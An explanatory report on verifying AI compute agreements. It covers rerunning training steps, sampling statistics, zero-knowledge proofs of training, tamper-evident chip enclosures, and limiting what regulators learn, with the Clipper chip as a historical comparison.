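A successful rerun shows that the recorded steps lead from one snapshot to the next. It doesn't show that the record is complete, so the verifier still has to compare the declared work with what all the chips could have done. A partial rerun also might not expose every false record. Baker and colleagues say more research is needed on how to test for code and data designed to deceive such a check. Devices on the network can collect some of the records, so they don't all have to come from the developer's own software.

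### Why two honest runs can differ

An honest developer can fail a strict comparison because GPUs don't always get exactly the same result twice. Computers round after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

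A GPU divides long sums among thousands of threads, which can finish in a different order on each run. The order affects rounding, so rerunning the same training step can produce slightly different weights, and the differences can grow over later steps. Since changing a single weight changes the hash, the verifier can't simply compare the hash of its result with the hash in the record.

The verifier can accept results that are close enough, but it then has to decide how close, and a dishonest developer may be able to hide changes within that margin. The other option is to make every calculation follow a fixed order, so that an honest rerun gives exactly the same numbers.

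Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Most of the delay came from the backward pass through attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. More recent work on scheduling this calculation has reduced the delay further. The slowdown is much larger when several chips split each layer of the model between them. Existing settings that make the chips combine their results in a fixed order slowed communication by 64% to 89%, and the researchers propose writing special software to avoid this.

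Even with a fixed order, the verifier needs compatible hardware, because different chips may round or combine numbers differently. Chips also occasionally make errors that nobody notices at the time. The researchers consider it an open problem to tell such an error from deliberate cheating. A sensible response to a mismatch would be to repeat the step on other chips and then check the steps around it, since a random fault is unlikely to recur in the same way.

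### How many checks are enough

A verifier can't repeat all the work, but it can calculate how likely a random sample is to expose cheating. Let p be the share of records that are false. One random check misses the cheating with probability 1 − p. If the checks are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

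If 1% of the records are false, the probability that 300 checks all miss them is 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are false, it needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/p checks, where p is the fraction of records that are false.

| Share of false records | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
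|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A sample of 300 records is about as likely to include a false one whether there are a million records or a billion, provided the share of false records is the same. This makes sampling attractive for large clusters, but poor at finding a single violation, since finding one false record among a million would require checking almost all of them.

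To choose how many records to check, the verifier has to decide how much hidden work would be serious. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s do about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year. Suppose the operator recorded a forbidden training run of 10^25 operations as something harmless. The run would make up about 0.8% of the year's work. If each record covered the same amount of computing, about 380 checks would have a 95% chance of finding part of it. For a forbidden run of 10^24 operations, the verifier would need about 3,800 checks to have the same chance.

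The formula assumes that the operator can't predict which records the verifier will choose. The operator must therefore commit to the records before the verifier chooses, and the verifier must choose at random. If the verifier always checked Monday's records, for example, the operator could cheat on other days. The formula also assumes that every piece of work has a record. Work done on hidden chips can't be in the sample, which is why membership matters.

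Finally, the formula assumes reliable checks. If a check detects a false record only half the time, the verifier needs about twice as many checks. Honest records can also fail by accident. If one in a thousand does, 300 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and 3,000 checks have a 95% chance. A verifier looking for rare violations therefore needs a check that almost never fails honest work, or a good way to investigate failures. This is the practical reason for using exact arithmetic, even though it slows a cluster by several per cent.

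### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Repeating a step requires the verifier, or a facility it trusts, to handle the developer's weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer keep both private. The developer writes the computation as a very long list of equations, such as "this number is the product of those two", and commits to all the numbers. It then encodes the list so that even one false equation causes errors almost everywhere. The verifier asks about a few random places. The developer's answers include enough random noise to hide the original numbers, but the verifier can still tell whether the equations hold.

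The difficulty is that making the proof takes so much computing. An early system took about an hour to prove one use of a model with 81 million parameters. A more recent system can prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning for a model with 13 billion parameters in about 250 seconds. Full training has many more steps and involves much larger models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that proving training would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself. At that rate, proving a 29-day run would take the same cluster about 40,000 years.

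Existing systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. Their mathematics works with exact whole numbers, so developers have to convert the model's rounded decimals first. The difference may not matter much for inference, but it does for training, because the purpose there is to show that particular chips did a particular series of calculations.

In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued that zero-knowledge proofs could cover the main training of frontier models. Their design proves only a random sample of the calculations. Before training, the developer commits to the model's structure, starting weights and data. During each step, the chips hash selected intermediate results, and separate devices hash the traffic between servers. The verifier later picks a step at random, and some of the numbers in it. The developer repeats the step and proves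 that those numbers, including their rounding, follow from the committed ones, without revealing the model's structure or weights.

The design saves work by checking only 4,605 random entries in a large table of results. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10^−20. But if only 0.01% were wrong, the same number of checks would find an error only about 37% of the time.

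The design could also enforce a limit on the computation used in training. Before training, the developer would commit to a maximum number of operations. The proof for each step would add that step's operations to a running total and show that the total was still below the maximum. The verifier would learn that the run had stayed within the limit without learning how the developer had designed the model.

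Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would cost the developer 2% to 10% of the training budget, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of that would go to exact arithmetic, whose cost they measured on a small model, but they have not measured the whole system at any scale. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. Of the thirteen open problems they list, the riskiest is proving the backward pass at a useful scale. Earlier systems have proved it only for light fine-tuning or for models with tens of millions of parameters, and in whole-number arithmetic instead of the GPU's own.

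The design also leaves out much of what leading developers do. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, traffic between chips in the same server, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The paper argues convincingly that the old estimate of a 500,000-fold overhead isn't a fundamental limit, but a regulator could not rely on the method today. For the next few years, rerunning randomly chosen steps in a secure facility is the more realistic way to check a training record.

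### Matching the model in use to the record

A verified training record ends with a particular set of weights. Customers and regulators also want to know whether the deployed model uses those weights. Attestation can show this if the software that loads the model hashes the weights and includes the hash in a signed statement.

Suppose the final hash in the training record begins 9f3c. A safety institute tests a model in a secure facility and records the same hash. When the developer deploys the model, each server signs a statement that it has loaded a model with that hash. The verifier can then connect the training record, the test results and the model that customers use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends a comparison of this kind to prevent a developer from submitting one model for testing and deploying another. The comparison takes little computation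 because the server needs to hash the weights only when it loads them.

The statement should cover the code as well as the weights, because a developer could remove a filter that blocks dangerous requests without changing the weights or their hash. Even a small, harmless round of fine-tuning changes the hash, so the rules have to specify which updates require new tests. The statement also covers only the servers that make it. A developer could run the tested model on 900 servers and a different model on 100 others, and the verifier would find out only if it knew that those 100 servers existed and had not attested.

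## Protecting the mechanism from tampering

A chip's signed statements about its location, use or model are worth little if the owner can tamper with the chip to change what it signs. Hardware security usually has the opposite aim of protecting the owner from outsiders. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), for example, calls for shielded racks, guarded entrances and protected cables to keep spies away from a developer's model weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings designed to protect AI models from hostile states.

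O'Gara and colleagues point out that in verification, the people using the chips may be the attackers. An owner has years to tamper with the chips, whereas a burglar in a data centre has minutes, or perhaps a night. The owner can also practise on spare chips in a private laboratory, and employs the guards. A shielded rack stops radio signals from leaking out, but the owner can unlock it.

An enclosure that keeps a spy's tools away from a chip could also keep the owner's tools away, if the owner can't open it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that companies will develop much of this tamper protection anyway, to stop the theft of model weights.

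### What "tamper-proof" and its relatives mean

O'Gara and colleagues define the terms by what an attacker can achieve.

- **Tamper-proof** hardware is impossible to interfere with for any attacker who matters, given their skills and budget. A locked safe is tamper-proof if the only attacker is a toddler.
- **Tamper-resistant** hardware makes interference too expensive for some attackers but not for all. The same safe may stop a burglar with a crowbar but not a gang with cutting equipment and a free weekend.
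- **Tamper-evident** hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has interfered. Anyone can tear the foil seal under the cap of a medicine bottle, but it is hard to put back.
- **Tamper-responding** hardware acts when it detects interference, like a cash box that sprays dye over the banknotes when a robber forces it open.

Writers often use "tamper-proof" to describe a goal. For example, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a tamper-proof enclosure around each AI chip and its guarantee processor, but accepts that early versions may have to compromise on security.

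### Meshes, radio, keys and seals

The main protections detect different things, and several of them stop working when the power goes off.

| Protection | What it detects | Does it work without power? | Cost in maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing mesh | Holes or cuts in the enclosure | Only with a battery | Repairs need a way to switch off the alarm safely |
| Radio monitoring | Changes inside the enclosure | Only with a battery | A new reference measurement after each repair |
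| Key derived from the enclosure | Damage to the enclosure | Yes, because damage stops the key from forming at the next start | A new key, and perhaps a new enclosure, after each opening |
| Erasure of secrets | Nothing itself; it acts on an alarm | Only with stored energy | New keys after a false alarm |
| Paired components | Swapped parts | Yes, because the check happens at the next start | Authorisation for each replacement part |
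| Seals | Opening | Yes | An inspector to replace them after each repair |
| Cameras | People handling the equipment | Only with a backup supply | Storage and review of the recordings |

A sensing mesh is a long, winding conductor inside the walls of the enclosure. A circuit measures its resistance, or its capacitance (how much charge it holds). Drilling through the wall breaks or disturbs the conductor and changes the reading. Designers can add sensors for light, temperature, radiation and voltage to catch attacks that leave the mesh intact.

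Radio monitoring covers the space inside. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes the method: one antenna in the case transmits, another receives, and the signal depends on everything the waves bounce off along the way. The system records a reference signal in a trusted place and compares later measurements with it. At each frequency, the measured signal H is

H = H₀ + D + A + N

where H₀ is the reference, D is harmless drift, A is the effect of tampering and N is random noise. The alarm sounds when H is too far from H₀. The receiver can't separate A from D, so heat, vibration or a moving fan can look like an intruder, and a threshold high enough to ignore the fans may also miss a small probe.

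*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a robot pushed a needle 0.3 mm thick into a working desktop computer at 250 places. The radio system detected the needle every time when it used a band of frequencies 7 GHz wide, but a band that wide overlaps with frequencies that regulators reserve for other uses. When the researchers narrowed the band to 20 MHz, the system missed 77% of the insertions.

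The researchers then added a panel of 64 small reflectors that could change how the waves bounced around the case. Across 50 random settings of the panel, the share of missed insertions at one frequency ranged from 36% to 70%. The panel also makes the signal harder to fake, because an attacker who has built a copy of the computer still doesn't know which setting is in use. The researchers set the alarm threshold just above the largest variation measured without the needle, so the test had no false alarms by design. A server that runs for years might well have some, though.

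A mesh or a radio needs power at all times, including on the way from the factory. O'Gara and colleagues compare this to refrigerated transport, which already keeps some goods cold for a whole journey. The alternative is to derive a secret key from the enclosure. Enclosures, like chips, vary slightly, so a circuit can measure a particular mesh's electrical properties and calculate the key from them. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function, or PUF. The device encrypts its important data and recalculates the key each time it starts. If someone has drilled through the wall while the power was off, the measurements change, so the device calculates the wrong key and cannot decrypt the data.

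*Technical Options* lists several limits. Measuring the enclosure and forming the key may take seconds, but the device may have to respond to a live attack within milliseconds. While the key is in use, it also has to be in the device's circuits, where an attacker might read it. A practical design would therefore use the PUF at start-up and then switch to active sensing. A wrong key disables the chip only if the locked data is something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. A single leak of that firmware by an employee could make every chip of that model usable again.

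### What to destroy when the alarm sounds

The mildest response to tampering is to erase the chip's secrets, as some commercial security modules already do. A chip that has lost its private key can't sign false reports, and nobody can copy the key to another machine. But the chip can still run computations, and an owner who wants it for hidden work may not mind losing the key. The verifier would only see that the chip had stopped reporting. *Technical Options* suggests that each chip send a regular "all OK" signal, so that investigators can follow up when a chip's signal stops.

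To enforce a limit on future use, the device has to disable the chip before an attacker reaches the circuit that enforces the limit. Proposed methods include blowing large numbers of microscopic fuses, applying too much voltage, and igniting a thin layer of reactive material on the chip. The fuses would have to be designed into the chip, while the voltage method might work on existing hardware. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) reports a trial of explosives in which some attempts pulverised the chip and at least one left it intact. An operator who installed an explosive device would also need permits, trained staff and approval for transport, so this method seems impractical for an ordinary data centre.

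A tamper response that destroys the chip is also dangerous if someone can trigger it on purpose. The design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore separates the tamper response from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. A false alarm could still destroy an expensive chip in the middle of a training run.

A gentler measure is to pair components, so that each part checks the identity of the others and won't work with a part it doesn't recognise. This guards against someone removing a protected chip from its server and using it elsewhere. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in data centres, a kind of conversion that pairing could prevent.

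Seals and cameras are the oldest methods and the easiest to add to existing servers. Data centres usually have cameras already, but the owner controls them. Aarne suggests using tamper-evident cameras that third parties can access, alongside attestation. Seals are far from perfect, and people have reportedly defeated some that date from the Cold War. But *Technical Options* argues that it would be difficult to defeat seals across a large part of a data centre without anyone noticing.

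### Why an AI server is harder to protect than a bank card

Most research on protecting hardware from its holder deals with smart cards and other small, low-power chips. The chip in a bank card uses a tiny fraction of a watt, has no fan, and is thrown away when it fails. Banks also use hardware security modules, which are sturdier devices that hold the keys for card payments. Manufacturers can surround a module's electronics with a mesh and seal them permanently.

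An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater, and that heat has to pass through the protective boundary. If the boundary lies between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If it surrounds the cooler too, it needs openings for air or liquid. *Technical Options* suggests blocking the air openings with metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path inside, and monitoring the foam's shape by radio. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no pipe crosses the boundary. These ideas still need testing at full power.

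Packaging also makes AI accelerators harder to protect. An accelerator consists of several pieces of silicon, including processors and stacks of memory, mounted side by side on a connecting layer. A smart card can keep its key and its calculations on one piece, but in an accelerator data constantly crosses between pieces, and an attacker may be able to separate and reassemble the pieces without altering any of them. The small features and many layers of modern chips make precise alterations harder to carry out, but they also make alterations harder for an inspector to find.

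Larger enclosures would need to be opened for repairs more often. If 5% of chips need replacing each year and failures are independent, an enclosure around one chip would have a 5% chance of needing to be opened in a given year. The chance would be 34% for a server with eight chips and 98% for a rack with 72. Designers could leave the rack sealed and let it run with fewer chips, but about 16 of the 72 would fail over five years. Running with failed chips is easier in racks where every chip connects to central switches than in Google's grid layout, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

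Large enclosures, however, are quicker to design and install, because a standard server tray or rack changes less from one chip generation to the next than the chips do. But anyone who gets into a large enclosure can reach all the chips at once. Adding a small barrier around each chip as well as a larger one around the rack would give some protection against this, but would also cause more alarms and more work for the repair staff.

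Even the best tamper-resistant products have limits, and they protect hardware that is easier to secure than AI chips. FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic devices. In April 2025, only four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, had its highest rating. Nobody has publicly broken them, though researchers did break an older IBM model. But according to *Technical Options*, a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available. The cost of defeating each device is hard to estimate, partly because the makers keep their defences secret.

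### Enclosures for AI servers so far

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a tamper-detecting enclosure on a working AI server. The 2021 radio system covered an ordinary 19-inch server, and the 2025 version covered a desktop computer. In April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* still listed enclosures for accelerators among the proposed solutions. The start-up TamperSec is developing one, and jonathan h says in a recruitment post on the forum LessWrong that it prevents even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. Outsiders will need test results before they can rely on such an ambitious claim.

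Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans to fit verification equipment to two servers with eight H100s each. An independent red team will then attack the setup, including by physically tampering with it, which may be the first such attack on AI hardware. Lucid also cites a review by Amodo, another organisation in the field, that grades physical security and audits as "not on track".

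*Technical Options* estimates that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to AI servers would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that a basic tamper-evident enclosure could be ready to deploy in one to three years. The aim is an enclosure that operators can add to existing data centres. It could be quicker and simpler to build than a tamper-responding enclosure, since it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism.

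### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Ansari argues that protection is good enough if it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and leaves traces when a state cheats. The model is nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts seals and cameras on nuclear material that a state could seize at any time. They can't stop the state, but they make it likely that others will find out. Ansari accepts that states have laboratories that can open and alter a chip, but thinks it economically implausible for them to do this to thousands of chips one by one. The standard is meant for covert adversaries, who want to avoid being caught. It depends on inspectors getting access, on cheaters being harmed by discovery, and on inspectors being able to tell cheating from a fault.

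Access for inspectors mostly has to be negotiated, but the number of visits can be modest. Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s in 12,500 sealed servers and wants to hide a training run of 10^26 operations within a year. At 40% utilisation, the run needs about 8,000 chips all year, so the operator must tamper with 1,000 servers, or 8%. An inspector who checks 36 servers at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one that was tampered with. If the operator repairs seals well enough that the inspector notices only half the time, the inspector needs 74 checks for the same chance of detection. A faster run wouldn't help the operator, because it would require opening more servers.

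The calculation fails if opening one chip reveals a flaw that all the others share, because the operator could then exploit it without opening the other 12,499 servers. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using a variety of designs, so that one flaw affects only some of the chips. They also note that operators replace AI chips every few years, which gives designers a chance to fix known flaws. Inspection also does not address smuggled chips in an unknown building, or flaws that someone hid in the chips during manufacture.

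Whether the risk of discovery deters tampering depends on how much the cheater stands to gain. At a 95% chance of detection, the expected loss outweighs the gain once the penalty is about 5% larger than the gain. A cloud company that could lose its export licence will probably be deterred. A government that expects a decisive military lead may not be, especially if inspectors come once a year and the forbidden training run takes a month, because it can finish the model before anyone finds the broken seals.

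Seals don't protect against a party that no longer cares who knows it is tampering. In December 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear site, then expelled the inspectors. The tampering was obvious, yet the country tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later. If an agreement on AI chips has to survive a party deciding to break it openly, it needs hardware that responds to tampering, or some other way to stop the chips.

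Telling cheating from faults looks like the weakest part of the argument for using AI chips for verification. At the 5% failure rate assumed above, staff would open about 4,200 of the 12,500 servers for repairs each year. An operator could try to hide 1,000 openings for tampering among these repairs, so a broken seal alone would not prove cheating. Broken seals are easier to interpret at a store of spent nuclear fuel, because it doesn't need new parts every day.

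This can probably be managed, but more through procedures than through better seals. The 4,200 repairs come to about 12 a day, so a small on-site team could watch them and reseal the servers. Rules could also require the operator to report each fault before opening the server and to keep the failed part for examination. *Technical Options* recommends developing such rules along with the enclosure, so that maintenance can't be used to hide tampering. MIRI's system for monitoring existing hardware relies even more on procedures. It treats guards, access controls and inspection as prerequisites, and doesn't rely on seals, PUFs or signing keys as its only layer of protection. The inspectors check that the monitoring devices are correctly installed and wired, which is much easier than looking for a change inside the silicon.

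## Limiting what the verifier learns

Seals and enclosures protect the verifier from a dishonest owner. The owner needs protection too, because a report detailed enough to expose cheating can also expose legitimate secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the central political obstacle to some international agreements on AI.

### What each report gives away

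| Report | What the verifier needs from it | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Location replies | Whether each chip is outside a restricted country | The size of the fleet and the sites of its data centres |
| Daily usage readings | The total number of operations | When a training run starts, pauses and ends |
| Cluster membership | Which chips worked together | How the developer splits its model between chips, a clue to the model's architecture |
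| Power readings | Whether the chips trained a model or served users | How busy the customers are, hour by hour |
| Training records | Whether the declared work took place | The data, code and weights |

All these reports are more sensitive when the chips belong to an army. A sudden rise in use at a defence ministry's data centre could be a sign that the ministry is preparing an operation. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can visit the facilities without seeing that equipment.

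Ordinary measurements can reveal private information. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of household electricity meters, whose detailed readings can show when people are at home and even which television channel they are watching.

### Leaks, surveillance and theft

Disclosure can harm the owner if a competitor learns trade secrets, for instance from an official who is careless or later changes jobs. O'Gara and colleagues add that fear of such leaks alone could make developers rush to stay ahead, with less regard for safety.

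The verifier might also misuse the information. A government that could see which customers rent a cloud company's chips, and when, might use the reports to watch political opponents or suppress lawful work.

The verifier's files would also be a target for theft, because a regulator that collects records from every large developer keeps in one place what a spy would otherwise have to steal from several companies.

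Each danger calls for a different defence, and only withholding information from the verifier protects it against all three. Criminal penalties may deter an official from leaking secrets, but they won't deter a foreign intelligence service. Encrypting the files hinders thieves, but the agency that holds the key can still read them.

### The ladder of disclosure

Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 H100s for 42 days. At 40% utilisation, the run takes 7.3 × 10^25 operations, and the developer has to show that it stayed below 10^26. The available methods for restricting what the verifier learns range from simple limits on coverage to advanced cryptography.

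The simplest way to limit what the verifier learns is to apply the mechanisms only to data-centre AI chips, which are a tiny share of all chips. This protects the public but not the developer in the example.

Coarser reports reveal less about the developer's work. A single total for the run could replace 2.1 million daily records, one for each chip on each day. The developer could also report months later, when the information is less useful to competitors, but the regulator would then be too late to stop the run. Even with totals, a verifier can still work out some details by subtracting one from another. If a company's monthly total jumps when it opens a new site, the increase shows roughly how much work the new site does.

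A yes-or-no threshold hides the total from the regulator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design in which the guarantee processors combine their counts and report only that the model took fewer than a given number of operations. The regulator can no longer look for gaps or odd readings, so it has to trust the devices that added up the counts.

Commitments let the regulator check the sum without receiving all the records. The developer hands over hashes of the 2.1 million records, and the regulator picks 300 at random for the developer to reveal. This protects individual records much better than it protects the total. More than 99.9% of the records stay hidden, but the regulator can estimate the total by multiplying the sample's average by 2.1 million. If daily counts vary by about 10% between chips, that estimate is typically within 0.6% of the true total.

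The developer can avoid this by having the check run inside its own building, on equipment that releases only the result. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes such a check for training. A trusted execution environment reruns a chosen training step for a few of the model's layers. If y is the recorded output and ŷ is the repeated one, the check fails when

‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ > τ

where τ is the rounding error that the verifier will tolerate. After similar checks on the rest of the training step, the environment returns only "pass" or "fail".

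The same arrangement works for safety tests. The regulator can test the model without seeing it, and the developer can't train the model to pass because it doesn't see the questions. But the developer can't be sure that the test does only what the regulator claims. Harack and colleagues propose testing the tests themselves. They also propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and inspect, as an alternative to using the developer's building. The tools are also immature. Ansari cites an assessment that they can't yet verify a workload in detail without seeing the customer's code or data.

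Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it, give the strongest protection because neither side has to trust a sealed machine. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) extends the idea to AI systems' work. For example, an AI could convince a drug company's prospective partner of a conclusion about a molecule without revealing the molecule's structure. The main obstacle is still the amount of computation these proofs require, which is one reason why IFP, a think tank, published a proposal for a $30 million research programme on verification hardware.

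### One claim in three forms

The table shows what the regulator would see in the example if it received raw logs, a signed total or a yes-or-no answer.

| Form | What the regulator receives | What it can work out | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | 2.1 million signed daily records | The number of chips, the dates, the utilisation, the number format and the breakdowns | The chips' counters |
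| Signed total | 7.3 × 10^25 operations | The rough cost of the run, and perhaps the size of the model | The counters and the device that added them up |
| Yes or no | "Below 10^26: yes" | That the total is somewhere below 10^26 | The counters, and the device that added them up and compared the total with the limit |

The raw logs would be useful to a competitor. High utilisation is hard to achieve on a large cluster, and the logs would show how high the developer's utilisation was and how often its chips had failed.

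Even the signed total is informative. It corresponds to about 51 million chip-hours, or roughly $100 million if an hour costs $2. A competitor who learned elsewhere that the developer had used 15 trillion tokens of text could use the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token to estimate that the model has about 810 billion parameters.

The yes-or-no answer reveals none of this and is all that a simple legal threshold requires. But it also gives the regulator the least to investigate if something looks wrong. A sensible compromise would be to ask routinely for the yes-or-no answer and keep commitments to the logs, to be opened only after a failed check or in a small random sample.

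### Why the number of questions needs a limit

A regulator that can choose new thresholds can recover the total. Suppose it asks whether the run took fewer than 5 × 10^25 operations and the answer is no, then asks about 7.5 × 10^25 and the answer is yes. Each question halves the range of possible totals. After seven questions, the regulator knows that the total lies between 7.27 × 10^25 and 7.34 × 10^25, a range about 1% wide.

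Repeating a single question can also leak information. Suppose the regulator asks every day whether the run has passed 5 × 10^25 operations. The answer changes on day 29, which shows that the developer is doing about 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day. At 40% utilisation, that requires about 50,000 H100s.

A set of n yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^n possibilities. Ten answers can narrow a secret down to one of 1,024 equal ranges, and 20 to one of about a million. The same limit applies to a dishonest safety test that uses "pass" and "fail" to smuggle out data. It would need 128 answers to reveal a 128-bit encryption key, but trillions to reveal the weights of a large model. A cap on the number of answers therefore limits how much data can leak, even if the developer has misjudged what the questions are for.

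Zero-knowledge proofs hide everything except the answer, so a cap is still needed. Adding random noise to answers helps, and differential privacy adds it in a way that strictly limits what anyone can infer. But a verifier who averages 100 answers to the same question, each with independent noise, reduces the typical error to a tenth. Noise is also awkward for a legal limit, because an honest developer just below the threshold might fail by chance.

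The simplest rule is to fix the threshold before training and allow one answer per run. If the regulator asks again, the device should repeat its stored answer. This limit should apply to each secret, not to each person asking, because otherwise two agencies could pool their answers.

### Structured transparency

Trask and colleagues use the term structured transparency for systems that follow preset rules about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. In a secret ballot, for example, everyone learns the result, but nobody learns how anyone else voted. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies this framework to AI governance. The framework's five parts fit the compute threshold as follows.

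| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Processing information without seeing it | Devices add up the chips' counts without showing them to the regulator |
| Output privacy | Preventing the answer from revealing the inputs | One yes-or-no answer per run |
| Input verification | Knowing that the inputs come from a trusted source | A certified chip signs each count |
| Output verification | Knowing that the calculation was correct | Attestation or a zero-knowledge proof covers the sum |
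| Flow governance | Controlling who can change the rules | No party can change the threshold or the question alone |

The framework helps to explain why raw logs are a poor choice. Once the regulator has a copy, no technology can stop it from using the copy for other purposes. The logs also reveal many facts the regulator doesn't need along with the one it does, just as a driving licence shows a barman a customer's address as well as their age. Giving the logs to an independent auditor doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to watch the auditor.

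Input privacy doesn't always need special chips. Suppose the developer trained at two sites, which did 40 and 33 units of work, where a unit is 10^24 operations. The first site splits 40 into two random-looking parts, 912 and −872, and the second splits 33 into −250 and 283. One organisation receives 912 and −250, which add up to 662. Another receives −872 and 283, which add up to −589. They publish only these sums, which together give the total of 73 units. Neither organisation learns either site's figure unless they share the parts they received. This is a simple form of secure multi-party computation. It works well for adding up a few totals, but training a model this way would take too many messages to be practical.

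### The Clipper chip

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 for encrypted telephones. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government kept a copy in two halves, one at the Commerce Department and the other at the Treasury. During a call, the chip also sent its serial number and the key for that call, both encrypted. Police with a court order could identify the chip, collect the two halves of its secret key and decrypt the conversation.

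The government kept the Clipper chip's encryption method secret. Companies and citizens were free to refuse the chip, and most did. By early 1996, AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure telephone devices, and some models didn't contain the chip.

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found in 1994 that a weak check allowed users to keep the encryption while making the government's access useless. NIST, the US standards institute, replied that the designers had known this was possible and that doing it took substantial time and trouble. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) argues that a sounder chip would have failed too, because the growing store of keys would have been a very attractive target and the AT&T device cost over $1,000 when software could increasingly encrypt calls for almost nothing.

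Nvidia drew the comparison with AI chips in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It published this after Chinese regulators summoned it over its H20 chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia argued that built-in controls create a single point of failure and undermine trust in American technology.

The Clipper comparison fits remote off-switches and licences well. Their signing key is a central secret much like the Clipper keys, and foreign buyers have similar reasons to refuse the product. The comparison also partly fits the guarantee processor, which can read everything that goes into and out of the AI chip, even if it reports only one word. The owner's privacy therefore depends on the processor's firmware, which can be updated.

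The comparison with Clipper is much weaker for a signed usage total, which contains no content and which the owner can read before passing it on. Clipper gave officials the content of private conversations without the speakers' knowledge. It was also meant for ordinary people's telephones, whereas large AI clusters belong to a small number of companies and states.

The market is also different, because people could use free software instead of a Clipper chip but have no such substitute for 50,000 H100s. Distrust might therefore not defeat a scheme for AI chips as easily, particularly if the law required it. That would be convenient for regulators, but it would also remove the check that defeated Clipper, so safeguards against abuse would matter more.

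### Who controls the rules

Strict privacy doesn't settle the objection that these mechanisms concentrate power, because a chip that enforces a rule locally can keep all its data secret and still let a government decide who may train a model. O'Gara and colleagues accept that a monitoring agency could gain too much control over companies and the public, and that attackers might take over its powers. They note that authoritarian governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship, so it is unclear how much control these mechanisms would add. That argument is weaker for countries that don't yet use such tools widely.

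One reply is to give the agency narrow legal authority. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that monitoring might be justified only for catastrophic risks, where later punishment could not remedy the harm. The law would define who could see which information and what they could do about a suspected breach. It would also provide for court review, protect whistleblowers and require the rules to be reassessed at least once a year. These limits are sensible, but a government that no longer respects the law could ignore them.

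Open designs let owners check for themselves that the mechanism sends only what the law allows. Chip makers could publish the mechanism without publishing the rest of the chip. However, a designer can still hide a weakness in a published design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency did this in two public encryption standards. They propose that rival states design the mechanism together and justify every choice to one another. If the states can't cooperate that closely, each side could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed.

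Requiring approval from several parties protects against a government that ignores its own laws. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the guarantee processor can refuse any update that the agreed parties haven't approved. The parties have to be independent of one another. Splitting the Clipper keys between Commerce and the Treasury offered limited reassurance because both departments answered to the same president.

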